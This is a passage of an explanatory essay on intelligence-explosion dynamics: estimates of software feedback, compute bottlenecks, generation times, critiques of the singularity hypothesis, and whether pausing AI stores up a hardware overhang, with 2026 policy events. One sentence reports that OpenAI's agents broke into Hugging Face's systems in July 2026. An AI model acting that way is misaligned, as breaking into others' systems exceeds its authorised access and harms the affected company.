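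Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from a recent estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

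This calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out the jump that a hardware overhang would produce. If the first copies made software research 16 times as fast, the first doubling would take about nine days instead of 4.5 months. Progress would accelerate from that faster pace if r were above 1, but even with r below 1, the burst could bring a great deal of progress before it faded.

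The average λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than twice as fast. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. With a λ of 0.4, the severe case from the discussion of parallel research, it takes about four and a half years. So if r is above 1, progress will accelerate, but this could take months or years depending on λ.

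The estimates of r themselves may be too high because AI companies were buying much more hardware during the years they cover. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on that hardware, as it did with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case, in which capability C depends on the efficiency of the algorithms A and the training computation T:

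C = min(A, T) · T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also grows. A million artificial researchers with a fixed stock of computers would soon reach that limit, even though software progress would have worked well in the past.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same record. Perhaps developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew they would soon have more hardware, and would have looked for different ones if their hardware had been fixed.

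(Total AI progress would slow down in any case if hardware stopped growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from using more computing. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast just to maintain today's overall pace.)

The estimates could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Neighbouring fields may have contributed ideas too, in which case the true r is lower if their staff grew faster than this count and higher if their staff grew more slowly. Most estimates omit improvements made after the initial training, which would raise r. The true r may also be higher because a model with better ideas could be worth more than any number of mediocre researchers.

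### Computing for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea before they know whether it works, and the tests need computers. After the jump there would be many more researchers but no more computers. The researchers could use the existing computers more carefully, but eventually they might all be waiting for test results.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all the computing available for research, labour and computing appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead accounted for how large experiments must be to be informative about the biggest models, each appeared to be of little use without the other, which would make a software-driven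 explosion impossible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, works out how fast progress could be with unlimited researchers. It uses a standard economic formula for combining labour L with capital K, which here means computing:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

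The pace of software progress can be modelled as Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is the amount of computing, L is the amount of research labor, α is the weight given to computing, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and the term with L vanishes as L grows without limit. If K is 1 and α is one half, Y then approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), which is 32 for ρ = −0.2. On this calculation, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast if the amount of computing stayed the same.

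A real company would not reach the ceiling immediately. If it had 2,000 researchers and gained the equivalent of 20 million, L would rise by a factor of 10,000. The table gives the resulting pace as a multiple of today's.

| ρ | Pace with 10,000 times as much labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 100 | none |

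Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and a study of American manufacturing implies about −0.4. At −0.4, 20 million researchers would make progress only five times as fast. Later doublings would also become harder while the ceiling stayed in place, so the pace would eventually fall again.

Davidson gives several reasons why these estimates may be a poor guide to AI research:

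- They mostly measure what happens within a year or so, before firms have reorganised. Over longer periods, businesses find ways to use whichever input has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.
- They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the formula over a factor of 10,000.
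- They count workers but not how clever or fast the workers are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making everybody as good as the best employee, instead of the median one, would speed up progress sixfold.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them.
- There may be ways to improve AI without large experiments, and developers need only one that works.

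The argument that experiments will need less compute is the most important, because if it is right, the bottleneck does not stay fixed. It works if small experiments predict well what happens in large models. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms would not reduce the compute needed, because they also lead to better models, which require more demanding tests.

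Davidson answers that companies have already faced this problem. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so companies ran fewer experiments close to that size, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is useful evidence against a hard limit, although the field also gained many researchers over that decade, who may have made up for the missing experiments.

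He also considers a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat so, after thinking through with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. They could stop failing experiments earlier, for example, or improve every part of the software. This is informed opinion rather than measurement. (He mentions a theoretical way round the limit, in which an infinite number of AI systems simulate the experiments by doing the arithmetic in their heads. He does not expect anybody to do this, and the systems would need computers for their heads.)

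He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing would matter little at first and a lot later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could, in less than a year, bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computation (the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Even a ceiling of 30 would allow a very large change, since a year's software progress would take about twelve days. The ceiling would limit how far the acceleration could go, but people living through the first months might not notice it.

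### How long each round takes

In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling takes.

Developers can sometimes train an existing model further or give it better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so successive rounds of improvement might keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues accept that such workarounds exist but say nobody knows how far they can go.

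Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that generation time matters more than most models allow. He defines it as the time an improvement takes to go once round the feedback loop and help produce the next one. Chan and colleagues' formula treats this time as zero, with every tiny gain contributing immediately to further research.

The difference between continuous and stepwise growth is easiest to see with a deliberately explosive rule. Let A start at 1 and grow at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose A increases only once a year, each time by the square of its current value. It then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A still grows very fast, but it remains finite after any number of years.

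Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and adding the same amount to A in each round is enough to reach infinity. If the rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their lengths add up without limit, so A cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the improvement in each round.

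Nobody expects infinite intelligence, so the result matters mainly for what it implies about finite growth. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can take just seconds to improve the program that tells a model how to use its tools, but they would soon exhaust the gains available without changing the model itself. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades.

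Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress begins at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles at a very high but steady rate, and finally progress levels off as improvements run out. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. In his paper, he stresses that a speedup can be dangerous without being explosive, because AI research that ran ten times as fast would bring a decade's progress every year.

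Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by treating progress like an epidemic. His reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the research has become. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the threshold is 1, but Burtsev also includes the length of a development cycle. An extra gain can't grow by more than the reproduction number per cycle, however much research takes place within the cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the gain would take almost two years to double if a cycle lasts six months, and about four months if it lasts one month.

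### Chalmers's claim and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers based his argument for an intelligence explosion on the claim that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are, it can build another that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. He supported this by pointing out that fairly small differences between people can make a huge difference to what they design, as between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and most people, who invent nothing comparable.

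In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that experience with other technologies suggests the opposite. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with several necessary stages can't go faster than its slowest stage, and that physical resources are limited. He also argues that enormous increases in computing have brought only modest gains in performance.

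Chalmers's argument depends heavily on proportionality, as small changes to his numbers show. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the people who started. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Even proportional gains do not guarantee a sudden change, because at six months per machine, reaching the twenty-fifth would take over twelve years.

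Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find is strong, but it doesn't settle whether progress would slow down. In one of his examples, Moore's law, sustaining progress took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, or just over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, so r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was around 5. If chips could have done the research themselves, their growth would have added far more researchers than the growing difficulty required. Estimates of r for AI software are much closer to 1, so Thorstad's doubts are more reasonable for software than for chips.

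His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. A shortage of computing power could limit the acceleration even if r is well above 1, though the evidence is too poor to say by how much. If ρ is −1, software progress could never be more than twice as fast as today without more hardware.

The argument about modest gains depends on how we measure performance. For example, Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear improvement in chess. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength. A program that gains 400 points increases its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold, so the same improvement is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. The chess record therefore gives little reason to expect either a slowdown or an explosion.

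Even a firm estimate of r above 1 would not prove Thorstad wrong, because the estimates concern how efficiently developers use computing. Ord says the usual models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that an explosion of intelligence itself still has no proper model. Millions of AI researchers that take less computing to run might never become much more intelligent than the first ones. This is less of a problem for the hardware-overhang argument, which begins with the number and speed of minds, but it weakens the conclusion that the jump would lead to minds far beyond human ability.

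### Measuring the loop before it closes

Companies already use AI in their research, so the feedback's growth should be visible before AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this intermediate stage. Acceleration sustains itself, without more people or hardware, if the product of three quantities is above 1. One is r. The others are how much research effort rises when the models become more capable, and how much more capable the models become when the algorithms improve.

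They put r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the gain to reproduce itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it.

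Even the 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate such gains, and research needs more than engineers' labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. The fourfold productivity gain would then be enough, but a twofold one would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

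Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is probably getting stronger, as newer models help more with research than older ones. Chan and colleagues also think the gains are approaching the threshold.

If AI progress crosses that threshold, the acceleration may still be brief. For example, if AI can make only half of a training run's calculations more efficient, Amdahl's law implies that the efficiency of the whole run can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations growth spurts. They also expect AI to improve first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including optimising AI software. The feedback could therefore speed up progress in programming and mathematics while doing much less for the rest of the economy.

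Anthropic's reports show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the company's research and development. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of this work in August 2026 under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. But these figures do not measure how fast the models improved. The best score on Epoch AI's index has stayed close to its trend since 2024. It rose 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while a sustained doubling of the pace would have added more than 30.

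A steady index is reassuring about the present but gives poor warning of self-amplifying progress. In Burtsev's model, AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it speed up, because the extra growth is very slow at first. Rapid progress can also come entirely from larger budgets, without any feedback. Measurements at a single company may miss the feedback, since companies learn from one another's improvements. The industry as a whole could be above the threshold for self-amplification even if each company on its own were below it.

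More useful evidence would come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. There is no public estimate of the last share, which largely determines how much a better model adds to research. Ord suggests that governments might also require leading developers to report their generation times, the intervals between one model and the next, because shrinking intervals could reveal a change before capability scores did.

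## Whether slowing AI development stores up a larger jump

A government that saw generation times shrinking might expect AI progress to accelerate and try to slow development. According to the overhang argument, this could backfire. If factories keep making more and better chips while researchers stop working on AI software, progress may be much more abrupt when the researchers start again. On this view, it is safer to develop AI early, while hardware is scarce.

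### The case for advancing early

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg worried that a late, sharp singularity would leave little time to make AI systems docile and would tempt developers to compromise on safety to be first. One response he considered was to remove the obstacles to better software right away, but he assumed somebody would already have done so if it were easy. Another was to prepare institutions for a late breakthrough, with "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law". He doubted this would happen, because hardly anyone would expect the breakthrough and nobody wants slower progress in chips.

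Sam Altman made a related argument part of OpenAI's strategy in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than people. Altman compared four futures, in which AGI comes early or late and the takeoff is slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff would be safest, partly because there would be less surplus hardware and developers would find it easier to coordinate.

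In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader thought the argument that delay stores up a larger jump was backwards, because companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computing than they did, so an AGI that arrived soon would have plenty of hardware to expand into. Another reader took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped for ten years, AGI might afterwards run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that "ten years" could mean ten years of steady work or ten years of nothing followed by a quick success. Steady work would produce weaker systems along the way, which would use the hardware as it arrived.

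In the same statement, however, Altman says that developers will probably have to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects may at some point have to limit how fast they increase the computation used for new models.

Others have used the argument directly against a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 account of a debate among people worried about AI, applies it to a proposed six-month halt. On this argument, hardware would keep improving during the halt, and companies would then make all the delayed progress in one jump. They would also miss the chance to find faults in the weaker systems they would otherwise have built first.

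This reasoning works only if hardware keeps growing during the pause, the pause ends suddenly, developers can quickly use the accumulated hardware, and the gradual path would have been safer.

### Two years of stored hardware

Suppose the hardware available for AI triples every year and developers enlarge their training runs at the same rate. Governments then stop the training of more capable models for two years. If chip production continues as usual, there will be nine times as much hardware when the pause ends. If the pause halves the growth rate, so that hardware takes two years to triple, there will be three times as much.

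Better algorithms could add to the jump. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, one chip could do what took eight at the start. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, so the last column of the table is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

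| Chip supply during the pause | Hardware at the end, compared with the start | With algorithms improving at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual growth | 9 times | 72 times |
| Growth halved | 3 times | 24 times |
| No growth | the same | 8 times |

Two ordinary years would also have brought a 72-fold increase, so the danger comes from skipping the systems in between, as it does when software arrives fifteen years late.

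Training also takes time. Suppose that hardware keeps growing as usual during and after the two-year pause, and that a developer then triples the size of its training run with each new model, taking four months to train and test each one. Over the first year, its runs will be 3, 9 and then 27 times as large as before the pause. Hardware will also have grown 27-fold since the pause began, so the developer will have caught up. It will have fitted three years of growth into one, but with two intermediate models to learn from. A less patient developer could attempt a ninefold increase immediately and risk an expensive failure. A participant in *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, another online discussion, calls this period catch-up growth and considers it the most dangerous part of a pause.

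Governments could lift the restrictions gradually. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes. He prefers lasting rules that require developers to show that each new stage is safe enough before they begin it. Developers would then put the stored hardware to use in steps. This would avoid a sudden end to the restrictions as long as the rules survived, but Carlsmith warns that a country could leave an international agreement after a change of leadership.

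AI Impacts concluded that other technologies had not built up an overhang of this kind. One reader replied that progress in most technologies is limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is developing AI. The lack of a precedent is therefore only weak evidence that AI would not have an overhang.

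### Whether the chips would keep coming

AI companies pay for many of the chips, so a pause might reduce the hardware growth that the argument assumes. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, a 2026 commentary from the investment firm Invesco, attributes demand for AI computing mainly to better models and wider use. Invesco concludes that a slowdown would threaten the first, but expects the effect on investment to be short-lived because existing models would keep getting cheaper and more people would use them.

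Businesses could use AI much more than they do now. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research in which generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes Maya Mikhailov, the head of an AI company, as saying most business customers don't use the newest models anyway.

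Anthropic spent more on computing for research and development in 2025 than on running its models, so a ban on training could remove a large part of the leading developers' demand for chips. But those developers had only a minority of the world's AI chips. It seems quite possible that the number of chips would grow at half the usual rate, but growth seems unlikely to stop without a legal limit on chips.

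If customers did keep chip production going, the new chips would already be in use when the pause ended. Developers would have to outbid those customers or turn them away before they could train much larger models, which would slow the catch-up a little.

### What the extra time would buy

Yudkowsky and Soares think advancing early would be suicidal. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building ever smarter systems as fast as possible won't teach people how. Some of this work has to be done in sequence, so it needs years, not just more researchers. They also believe that intelligence has thresholds, so AI could advance abruptly even if nobody slows its development. If they are right, rushing ahead uses up the time for safety research without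 making the change gradual.

Altman gave a reply in his 2023 statement, where he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that remains true, a year of research with powerful systems may achieve more than a year spent waiting for them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, partly agrees, although it favors slowing AI down. Its priority is gaining time late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and AI systems can help with the safety research. It estimates that earlier restrictions would mostly lengthen the period before AI can fully automate programming, and add less time to the takeoff itself.

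In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these estimates, a two-year pause would lower the risk to 48%, but it would do more harm than good if the rush to catch up afterwards added more than two points. If safety research progressed five times as fast as he guesses, the rush would have to add more than ten points for the pause to do more harm than good. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and nobody has measured how much danger the catch-up would add.

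Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of not believing his own argument, because after citing the overhang as a reason to hurry, he set out to build far more computing hardware, which adds to the stock that a later breakthrough could use. Altman's defenders can answer that hardware is not an overhang while developers are using all of it to train and run their best models, and that chips would have improved without him. This answer is a reasonable defence of the argument but a weak defence of his chip plans, since someone who feared surplus hardware would hardly want to raise money to produce more of it. The argument could still be right even if Altman made it in bad faith.

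### When rivals carry on

A company that pauses alone doesn't stop chip factories or its competitors. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and attract the company's customers, investors and researchers. Countries have the same problem. Alexander notes that if America paused and China did not, America would be where it started, except that China would have caught up.

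The risk of losing ground to rivals is a strong objection to pausing alone, but it doesn't fit well with the fear of an overhang. If rivals carry on, they will use the new hardware and build the intermediate systems, so the world will see no jump when the company returns. If everyone stops, hardware does accumulate, but nobody loses ground to a rival. A pause causes both problems in full only if the rivals continue in secret or are too far behind to build the systems that the leaders skip.

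Chinese developers may be in that last position for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about six or seven months behind the American leaders, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not follow closely. Following lets them train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that already work. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Hardware would therefore accumulate for about the first year of a two-year American pause, after which Chinese companies would begin to build more advanced systems.

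ChinaTalk concludes that a partial slowdown would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose fairly little of their lead, especially while China is short of chips.

Carlsmith doubts that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and 10% if both countries go slowly. If the other country is willing to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk for everyone, including you, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could then prefer to wait if each trusted the other to wait, although a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush anyway.

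### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

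Most of them want to avoid an extreme acceleration once AI automates AI research. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Pacing in this sense aims for a slow takeoff, which Altman also wanted in 2023. The overhang argument counts against pacing only if the restrictions cause a faster takeoff later.

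Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported at the end of July that Altman, too, had discussed a need to slow down. That month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

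These pauses were far too short to build much of an overhang. If hardware triples every year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks and about 13% in six. OpenAI also kept using its computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing "moved rather than stopped" during the slowdown, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. A company that delays one large training run can still improve the methods it will use in the next one.

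Chip sales also kept growing. On 26 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, up from $96 billion the quarter before.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries and, eventually, a global agreement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him.

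Donald Trump refused, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and the Chinese government dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. Neither objection was about stored hardware. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website that month that the company would hold back further scaling when necessary, but that broader interventions were required. He also wrote that increasing computing power drives progress in AI, which is why a growing stock of chips matters even when a developer holds back.

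The AI Futures Project, which supports a slowdown, gave the clearest warning about an overhang in this dispute. If an international agreement kept computing power out of AI development and then collapsed, that computing power could fuel a very fast takeoff, so the Project calls it "dry tinder". The Project worries more about an agreement that lasts many years than about restrictions in one country, which it expects to delay AI development by a year at most.

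### Limits on training, on release and on chips

The size of the overhang depends on what the rules restrict. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring American companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. This would leave up to 5% for making models more capable. In a full pause, companies would have to use all their computing to serve customers.

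Such limits on training let people keep using existing AI, but they also let developers keep all their hardware. A company that raised the share of its computing used for new models from 5% back to 50% when the rules ended would have ten times as much for that work without buying any chips. It might also have spent the pause preparing training data and finding more efficient ways to run its models. The Project names both as weaknesses of a full pause.

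If governments instead restrict only the release of new models, developers can keep training them. ChinaTalk considers a rule that makes American companies hold each model back for an extra six months of testing. After the initial gap, customers would get improvements at the usual rate, six months late. An indefinite ban on release would be riskier. Companies could finish several generations of models while the world's supply of hardware kept growing, and ending the ban would then resemble the opening example of a finished program and a million computers ready to run it. Even during the ban, a company could use its unreleased models to speed up its own research. To address that problem, the AI Futures Project separately proposes letting companies use AI in their research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.

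Limits on chips are the most direct remedy, because they reduce the stock of hardware. This is roughly what Sandberg meant when he mentioned slowing Moore's law. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on AI chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, but these limits mainly change who gets the chips. They would not shrink the world's stock if American data centres bought the chips that China could not.

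Even with a complete freeze on new chips, algorithms would still produce the eightfold gain in the last row of the table. Research on algorithms is also much harder to detect than the construction of a data centre. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. He therefore suggests tightening limits on computing over time.

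Chip factories could form an overhang too. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen point out that new factories take a long time to build, which would slow developers who needed more chips than existing factories could make. But when they wrote, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Converting the rest could have increased the supply of AI chips more than sixfold without a new factory. If a treaty limited AI chips but let the same factories make phone processors, much of that capacity would be available as soon as the treaty ended.

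The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements, so that a country could not leave an agreement and keep its hardware. Carlsmith mentions a related idea, in which countries build their approved data centres where the other side could attack them if cooperation broke down. Either arrangement would reduce the overhang by putting the hardware at risk, but it would also give each country a reason to strike first if it thought the agreement was about to fail.
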